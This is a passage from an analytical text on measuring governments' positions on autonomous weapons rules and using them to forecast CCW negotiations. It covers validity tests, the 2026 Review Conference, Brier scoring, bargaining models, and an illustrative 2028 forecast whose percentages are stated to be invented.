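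Germany is the hardest case. If its earlier statements clearly supported a binding instrument, the coders read them correctly, and the concept needs to be split into "wants a treaty eventually" and "would accept obligations now". If those statements only praised a mix of prohibitions and regulations, the coders were wrong to count them as support for a treaty. Rereading the statements should show which explanation is right, unless Germany changed its position in between.

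A disagreement between two sources is good evidence of error only if both address the same question, date from about the same time, and state the position of the same government rather than of a minister or a group. Checking this takes a few minutes per country and should come before any recoding.

### Discrimination

Many UN votes follow alignment with or against the United States, so a measure of positions on weapons might only measure that alignment. In *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control*, Risse (2022) tried to avoid this problem. Risse and a student assistant read 1,178 General Assembly resolutions from 1994 to 2017 and judged whether each one strengthened or weakened arms control. A yes vote on a text that clearly strengthened it scored 1, an abstention 0.5 and a no vote 0. Risse reversed the scores for texts that clearly weakened it. Texts with mixed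 effects had their own scoring rules, and Risse dropped those mainly about something other than arms control.

The resulting scores were largely uncorrelated with general ideal points and correlated more strongly with a survey of governments' preferences on controls for the small-arms trade. This is the pattern the test requires, but the low correlation with ideal points is weaker evidence than it seems. Almost 92% of the votes counted as support. When nearly every state scores close to the maximum, chance differences in voting make up much of the variation between states, which weakens correlations with any other measure. The survey is therefore the more important comparison.

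Individual scores were also plausible. Japan, whose constitution restricts the use of force, had the highest average (0.980), and the United States had the lowest (0.808). The American score was 0.742 under George W. Bush and averaged 0.843 under Bill Clinton and Barack Obama.

The list of 12 opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons passes a rough version of this test. Eight are the United States and countries close to it, but the list also includes Belarus, North Korea and Russia. Only four of NATO's 32 members are on it: Estonia, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Alignment with the United States therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a state opposes a treaty.

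A simple correlation would miss opposition concentrated at both ends of the scale. A better check is to sort the 193 members by ideal point, divide them into three equal groups and compare the share of opponents in each.

### Prediction

Adcock and Collier's version of this test starts from a relationship that there is already good reason to believe exists. If the data don't show it, researchers should suspect the measure first. Bailer and Weiler's climate data pass the test. Developing countries wanted developed ones to cut emissions by 42.2% on average, while developed countries favoured 31.1%. The reverse would have been hard to believe, because governments would have been arguing against their own interests.

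If the codes measure positions on autonomous weapons, states coded as supporters should be more likely to propose negotiations. The test is circular unless the codes predate the proposal. Belgium, New Zealand and five other states formally proposed negotiations in October 2026, so the tracker's January 2026 totals are early enough.

But seven states are too few for a strong test. In January the tracker counted 127 of 192 countries as supporters. If seven countries were drawn at random, all of them would be supporters about 5% of the time, so even a perfect result would be only moderate evidence that the codes predict anything. Comparing the codes with who voted for or objected to a particular draft would be a better test, because it would involve many more governments.

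A failed prediction is also hard to interpret. A state coded as a supporter may not back a proposal because it dislikes the forum, has too few diplomats or has changed government since it was coded.

### No standard of truth

Survey researchers can sometimes check a person's claim to have voted against the official record, but no such record exists for what a government would accept in a negotiation. Ministers keep this private to protect their bargaining position, and they may not have decided what they would accept.

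Scholars disagree about how serious this is. Bailer and Weiler cite Christopher Achen, one of the editors of the European Union project's 2006 book, who thinks sincere positions can be measured, and Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who thinks this is practically impossible because a diplomat gains by taking a strategic position when others are unlikely to discover the true one. Risse reports that some scholars dismiss UN debates as empty talk, while others think governments can be honest there because so little depends on the debates. The argument that governments can be honest seems stronger for a government with no interest in the weapons than for one that is developing them.

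Researchers therefore have to use substitutes, and each has its own bias. Interviews can reveal reasons that never appear in a speech, especially if the interviewer promises confidentiality. But diplomats are used to defending the official line, and those from a foreign ministry may not know what the defence ministry would accept. Governments with few staff are also less likely to have anyone available to interview.

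Leaked or archived cables, the internal messages between embassies and capitals, are more candid than public statements because their writers did not expect them to be published. A leak usually exposes one government's files, so it shows other governments as that government's diplomats saw them. Those diplomats may also have slanted their reports to please their superiors. Archives are more orderly than leaks, but officials choose what to release, and many governments keep diplomatic papers closed for 20 or 30 years. Papers from the first expert meetings on autonomous weapons, in 2014, would then open between 2034 and 2044.

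Of the three signals, ratification commits a state the most, because it is binding. But it requires a treaty, and none exists for autonomous weapons. It also depends on parliaments, courts and spare administrative capacity. Colombia consistently supported a comprehensive Arms Trade Treaty and signed it, but had not ratified it as of 2022. Risse attributes this mainly to other priorities, such as peace negotiations, and notes that the Constitutional Court had rejected a first attempt on procedural grounds. Anyone who checked the codes against ratification would have marked "supports" as wrong for Colombia, although it was almost certainly right.

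## Using coded positions to forecast AI agreements

To forecast an agreement, a researcher needs to know how the meeting will decide as well as where governments stand. At the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, most governments wanted to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, but Russia and the United States prevented it. The same codes would have produced a good forecast if the researcher had looked for likely objectors, and a very poor one if the researcher had counted supporters.

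### From codes to a probability

A forecast takes six steps:

1. **Define the event.** Nobody can score a forecast of "progress on autonomous weapons". "The conference adopts a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument" either happens or doesn't.
2. **Identify the decision rule.** Different governments matter under consensus than under a majority vote.
3. **Weight the states.** Under consensus, look for governments that might object. Under majority rule, estimate how everyone will vote.
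4. **Add a base rate.** Find out how often similar attempts succeeded.
5. **State a probability.** "Unlikely" may mean 5% to one reader and 30% to another.
6. **Score the forecast afterwards.**

The usual score for a forecast of a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80%, 30% and 10%, and only the first happens. The scores are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, with an average of 0.047. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better by answering 50% every time.

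### How the Review Conference ended

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama came to the conference proposing 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, adds that they wanted three sessions and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting.

The conference ran from Monday 16 November until before dawn on Saturday 21 November. It gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. According to Jurist, states put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished.

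The United States favoured voluntary, non-binding norms. Russia argued that international humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and its procedural objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Israel opposed binding rules too.

The mandate shrank in stages. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced the wording:

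| Time | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" and "protocol" in dispute, with weaker alternatives beside them |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
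| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

A coder should look for a second account, because the final talks were closed and Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for binding rules. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) confirms the most important change. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told the agency that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate".

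A series of drafts like this is unusually good evidence, because each text a government rejects shows a limit on what it will accept. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 text, then let the 3:30 text through. A coder can record that Russia accepts drafting work with no commitment about the result, but not that it is "open" to a treaty. The limit may be temporary, since the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

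Løvold's conclusion that Russia and the United States got what they wanted is fair with regard to their veto, because the new mandate keeps the consensus rule. But the United States had proposed five more years of work on an explicitly non-binding text, and it accepted two years with the legal form left open. Supporters of a treaty mandate did not get one, but they did get a shorter timetable than the United States had proposed.

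People already interpret the result differently. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", while Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said it put the matter off for two more years. Thöni told AFP that the coming work should establish which weapons the law can forbid and which it can regulate, although the words "prohibitions and restrictions" had been dropped from the mandate a few hours earlier. Coding consent to the mandate as support for Thöni's reading would misrepresent Russia's position.

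### Counting supporters and counting objectors

A forecaster could have predicted most of this. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny was reporting that Russia, the United States and Israel, among others, were working against a timetable for a binding instrument, and the consensus rule was publicly known.

The table compares three ways to forecast whether the conference would adopt a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. The conference didn't adopt one, so o is 0.

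| Method | Basis | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters in September | 70 of the 128 parties would negotiate on the GGE's text | 55% | 0.30 |
| Supporters during the conference | 98 states supported or were open to a binding instrument | 77% | 0.59 |
| Blocking rule | Three known opponents would all have to give way | 5% | 0.0025 |

The first two forecasts turn a share of the parties into a probability. A headline about 98 supporters encourages readers to do something similar, though few forecasters would do it openly. The count also rose during the week, so a forecaster who followed it would have become more confident as the talks failed.

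For the third forecast, suppose that Russia had a 10% chance of accepting the mandate, the United States 20% and Israel 30%. If they decided independently, the chance that all three would accept would be 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.6%. Their decisions aren't independent, because a government faces more pressure when it objects alone. The chance that all three accept still can't be higher than Russia's 10%. A forecast of 5% lies between these limits.

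These percentages are invented, and hindsight probably makes them fit the outcome too closely. But the method doesn't depend on hindsight, because the three names, their objections and the decision rule were all public before the conference opened.

One event is also a weak test. Anyone who always answers "no" to questions about new CCW treaties will score well most years. A better test adds a question whose answer was less obvious, such as whether the conference would extend the GGE's work in any form. The same blocking rule points towards "yes", because the United States had proposed more work. A 75% forecast would have scored 0.0625. Applying the rule to several possible texts, from strongest to weakest, gives a much more useful forecast than applying it only to the one campaigners want.

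The number of supporters still matters a little under consensus, because it affects how much pressure an objector faces. That pressure may be why the conference produced a mandate at all. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

Second-hand reports can cause errors in either method. Bot Mutiny lists France and Germany among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October, while BriefTea's summary of Guardian reporting states that both resisted being bound at the conference. Both reports may be right, since a government can ask for talks and still resist obligations. A coder should find each country's own statements before using its code in a forecast.

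### Giving more weight to active states

When decisions require consensus, a forecaster needs to find possible objectors among 128 parties. One option is to look at which states speak most. Of the 26 most active states that Automated Decision Research recorded at the GGE's March 2026 session, 8 (31%) did not support a binding instrument. That is about five times the share of opponents in its whole tracker.

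Most of the information comes from leaving out the quiet states, and weighting the remaining 26 by how often they spoke makes almost no difference. Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil each spoke at least ten times, and the other 21 at least five times. If those five states count for ten points each and the others for five, the eight opponents have 50 of 155 points, or 32%, compared with 31% if every state counts equally.

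Opponents are much more likely than supporters to be active. Eight of the 12 opponents on the tracker's January list were among the 26, compared with 13 of the 130 supporters. At the GGE's final session, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more by the last morning, and all three were on the list of opponents.

Activity is a good first filter because it shows how much a government cares, but it doesn't show what the government will do. Austria spoke more than any country except Russia in March, and it was pushing for a treaty. South Korea spoke a great deal in September, yet the press accounts of November don't name it among the governments that blocked the mandate. A government that has said nothing for years can still object on the last night of negotiations. A count of interventions also understates how many states care, because one speech for the African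 Group may represent dozens of governments.

### From votes to ratifications

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. For the CCW, the closest cases are earlier attempts to agree a protocol. In 2003 the parties agreed one that requires states to help clear unexploded munitions after a war. Since the late 1990s they have also tried and failed to agree protocols on anti-vehicle mines and on cluster munitions. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) repeats the Guardian's statement that the CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years, which is right only if we leave out the 2003 protocol.

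That makes one success in three attempts, which is a tiny sample. The success required governments to clean up after a weapon rather than give one up, so one in three probably overstates the chance of success for autonomous weapons.

Forecasting how many states would join a treaty once it existed requires a different base rate. The table compares how many states voted for each of three disarmament treaties, or for the call to negotiate it, with how many later signed and joined.

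| Treaty | Vote | Yes votes | Signed | Parties | Parties per 100 yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons ban | Adoption of the text, July 2017 | 122 | 95 | 74 (late 2025) | 61 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Adoption of the text, April 2013 | 154 | 130 | 116 (2025) | 75 |
| Landmine ban | General Assembly call for a treaty, December 1996 | 156 | 133 | 161 (early 2026) | 103 |

The last column is a ratio, not the share of yes voters that joined. The landmine figure exceeds 100 because states that had abstained or missed the vote joined later, and it would be higher without the recent withdrawals. To get the true share, a researcher has to match each state's vote to whether it joined. For a forecast about a particular country, only these individual records matter. The United States voted for the 1996 call for a landmine ban but never joined the treaty. Sweden and Switzerland voted for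 the text of the nuclear ban but have not signed it.

Ratification also takes time. The nuclear ban reached 50 ratifications a little over three years after its adoption, and the Arms Trade Treaty took about 18 months. If 120 states voted for a treaty on autonomous weapons, these ratios would suggest between 73 and 124 parties after a decade or so, and far fewer in the first three years.

These ratios come only from attempts that produced a treaty, so they can't show how likely a treaty is. All three texts were also adopted without requiring consensus. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a consensus conference in March 2013, and its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote five days later. Governments' positions had hardly changed in those five days, so the different outcome came from the change in decision rule.

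### Models of bargaining

Some political scientists calculate a predicted outcome directly from governments' positions. The simplest method, the compromise model, needs three numbers for each government: its position (x), its power (p) and its salience (s), meaning how much it cares about the issue. As Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, explains, the predicted outcome is a weighted mean:

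O = Σ(x × p × s) / Σ(p × s)

The following example uses a scale for the legal form of rules for autonomous weapons, where 0 means existing law only, 50 a non-binding text and 100 a binding instrument. The power and salience figures are invented.

| Actor | Position | Power | Salience | Weight (p × s) | Position × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty supporters, as a bloc | 100 | 50 | 0.9 | 45 | 4,500 |
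| United States | 50 | 30 | 0.7 | 21 | 1,050 |
| Russia | 0 | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 86 | 5,550 |

The prediction is 5,550/86, or about 65, which represents an agreement somewhat stronger than a non-binding text. Doubling Russia's power to 40 lowers the prediction only to 52. In a consensus forum, Russia can hold the result at 0 by itself, which no plausible power score in this formula can reproduce. The model suits talks in which everyone expects some deal and bargains over its content. It leaves out what happens if the talks fail, and a government that is content with failure has the most bargaining power.

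Power is also hard to measure. The Shapley-Shubik index, a standard measure, counts how often a government's vote would turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Under unanimity all governments score the same, because each one can block a decision. If all 128 CCW parties had equal power and cared equally, the weighted mean would become a plain average. With 100 parties at position 100, 25 at 50 and three at 0, it would predict 88. This method would amount to counting supporters and would have the same weakness.

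The best-known tests use data from the Decision-making in the European Union project on 162 disputed issues from when the EU had 15 members. Golub reports that the compromise model with voting-power scores typically missed the outcome by 17 to 27 points out of 100, depending on the procedure. A plain average of the positions did just as well, but the compromise model still beat most of the more elaborate models.

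Part of the trouble may be that formal votes are a poor guide to influence. In the studies that Golub reviews, states with more votes did no better at getting what they wanted, and sometimes did worse. Golub used a computer to search for the power scores that best fitted the 162 outcomes. These scores can show which states seem to have influence out of proportion to their votes, but because they were fitted to known outcomes, they need to be tested on new ones before anyone uses them to forecast.

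Bueno de Mesquita tested a newer model in which governments can threaten and coerce one another as well as compromise. He reported that it outperformed rival models in most tests on EU data. Models like this look better suited to arms control, where threats and walkouts are common.

### The published forecasts for Paris

A fairer test is to publish a forecast before the event. Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues did this for the climate talks of December 2015 in *Predicting Paris* (2016). They split the negotiation into 13 issues, such as the legal form of emission targets and who should pay, and gave each issue a scale from 0 to 100. They then coded the positions of 16 countries and groups from 185 documents, with help from interviews, and estimated the influence, salience and flexibility of each country or group.

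Two models used these inputs. In the Exchange Model, governments give way on issues they care less about in return for concessions on others. One version allows trades across all 13 issues, and another only between related ones. In Bueno de Mesquita's Predictioneer's Game, governments bargain in pairs, one issue at a time, and may coerce each other. More than two months before the conference, the team also asked 38 experts for their own predictions.

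| Method | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Average of the experts' predictions | 14.9 |
| Exchange Model, related issues only | 18.6 |
| Answering 50 on every issue | 18.8 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 19.5 |
| Individual experts | 20.8 |
| Exchange Model, all issues | 24.4 |

Predicting 50 on every issue would have done about as well as the better models, which is discouraging given the work that went into the models' inputs. Sprinz and colleagues don't include this baseline, but it can be calculated from the outcomes they list. They found no statistically significant difference between the averaged experts and any of the models, partly because they had only 13 issues. The averaged prediction did beat the individual experts on all 13, because optimists and pessimists cancelled each other out.

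Every method underestimated how binding the emission rules would be. The outcome scored 70 on that scale, which means a binding agreement that obliges countries to have a target and report on it but does not make the target itself binding. The experts' forecasts averaged 60, and the models' forecasts ranged from 45 to 53.

When the options are distinct texts rather than amounts of money, a forecaster should report how many experts chose each option, because the average can differ from the option most of them expected. Climate Home News reported the experts' answers on four of the issues before the conference. On one of them, two-thirds expected a text that required developed countries to pay and invited others to contribute. That option scores 20, and it was the outcome. The average of all the answers was 33, because a minority expected much wider duties.

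Scoring the forecasts was also hard. Sprinz and colleagues asked 12 other experts to place the final Paris texts on the same scales. Six replied, and their answers differed by more than 20 points on eight of the 13 issues, so Sprinz and colleagues coded the outcome themselves. Anyone who forecasts the legal form of the GGE's instrument will face the same problem, since "elaborate an instrument" could score 50, 100 or anything between. The forecaster should write down beforehand which wording counts as which outcome.

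Models may be better at finding obstacles than at predicting the final text, and finding obstacles is closer to what a forecaster of CCW talks needs. Before the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, the Exchange Model correctly identified the two issues that would block a comprehensive agreement, according to Sprinz and colleagues.

### Filling in undeclared states

More than 50 countries have not declared a position on a treaty, and a forecaster may want to estimate what positions they would take. Two studies looked for features that predict a government's position.

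Ondřej Rosendorf's *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots* treats preventive arms control as a response to military innovation that governments expect. According to its conclusion, as quoted on Altmetric, a site that collects online mentions of research, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States will be very hard to include if campaigners keep insisting on prohibition. Three of those four opposed binding rules in November 2026. Asking for less than a ban may help, but it wasn't enough in Geneva, where supporters dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" and still had to give up "negotiate".

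An Indian study tested six possible explanations for countries' positions on a weapons ban: domestic development of the weapons, ethics and human rights, military requirements, public opinion, technical capabilities and trade potential. Only military requirements and technical capabilities correlated significantly with positions. The study then used those two factors in a regression to predict the positions of countries that had not declared one.

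Using a regression to predict undeclared countries' positions is reasonable for a General Assembly vote, where a few errors hardly affect the total. It is risky for a consensus forum. If the regression gets 90% of 54 undeclared countries right, about five predictions are still wrong, and one of those countries could be the one that objects. The data also include few opponents to fit the regression on. And the method assumes that silent governments hold the same positions as vocal ones with similar armies, although some are silent because their interests conflict. The language models that UNBench tested on Security Council votes could also predict the missing positions, with much the same risks.

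A predicted position should therefore stay out of the tracker's totals. The coder can record it in a separate column and check it when the government states its position. After a few years, those checks would show how accurately the regression predicts positions.

### An illustrative forecast for 2028

This example forecasts whether the parties to the CCW will adopt a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 31 December 2028. The parties decide by consensus. Every percentage below is invented to show the method.

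Three things would have to happen. First, the GGE would have to finish a text, which we put at 50%. Second, Russia, the United States and Israel would all have to accept that it should be binding, which we put at 10%. The current American administration is due to stay in office until January 2029, so a change of president is unlikely to help in time. Third, no other party could object, and none will if every code is correct. In that case, the forecast is 0.5 × 0.1 × 1, or 5%.

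The codes may be wrong in either direction. Some governments coded as supportive or open may privately oppose an agreement and let Russia object for them. If 20 of them have serious military interests in these weapons, and each independently has a 5% chance of being a hidden opponent, the chance that there are no hidden opponents among them is 0.95^20, or 36%. Governments coded as "opposes" may be taking a bargaining stance and may be more flexible than they sound.

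| Assumption about the codes | Text finished | Known opponents accept | No hidden opponent | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 50% | 10% | 100% | 5% |
| Some "open" codes hide opposition | 50% | 10% | 36% | 2% |
| "Opposes" codes overstate opposition | 50% | 30% | 100% | 15% |

Allowing for coding error turns a 5% forecast into a range of 2% to 15%. Scoring requires a single number, so the forecaster has to decide how likely each row is. Weights of 50% on the 5% forecast and 25% each on 2% and 15% give an average of about 7%. The average is higher than 5% because a low probability can rise further than it can fall.

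The second row assumes that errors in the 20 codes are independent. If one rule in the codebook produced all 20, they would tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that all 20 are wrong and a 95% chance that none is, and the forecast is 4.8% instead of 2%. A forecaster who knows which rule produced each code can judge which assumption is closer to the truth.

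The CCW's record of one success in three attempts is a reason to raise the forecast a little, perhaps to 10%. That forecast will score 0.01 if no protocol exists at the end of 2028 and 0.81 if one does.

A small change to the event being forecast can change the probability more than all the coding errors. Suppose we ask whether states will adopt a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in any forum by the same date. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready for a process outside the CCW. Such processes can be quick. Negotiators finished the landmine ban less than a year after Canada invited governments to write one, and the nuclear ban about seven months after the General Assembly voted for talks. But many supporters will probably wait to see what the GGE produces. If an outside process has a 25% chance of starting in time and then a 40% chance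 of finishing, it adds roughly ten percentage points, and the forecast rises to nearly 20%.

New information should also affect the two forecasts differently. If the United States or Russia said it accepted a binding protocol, the first forecast would rise sharply, while 20 new supporters would barely change it. Those 20 supporters would matter more to the second forecast, because governments are more likely to start a separate process if they expect enough others to join.
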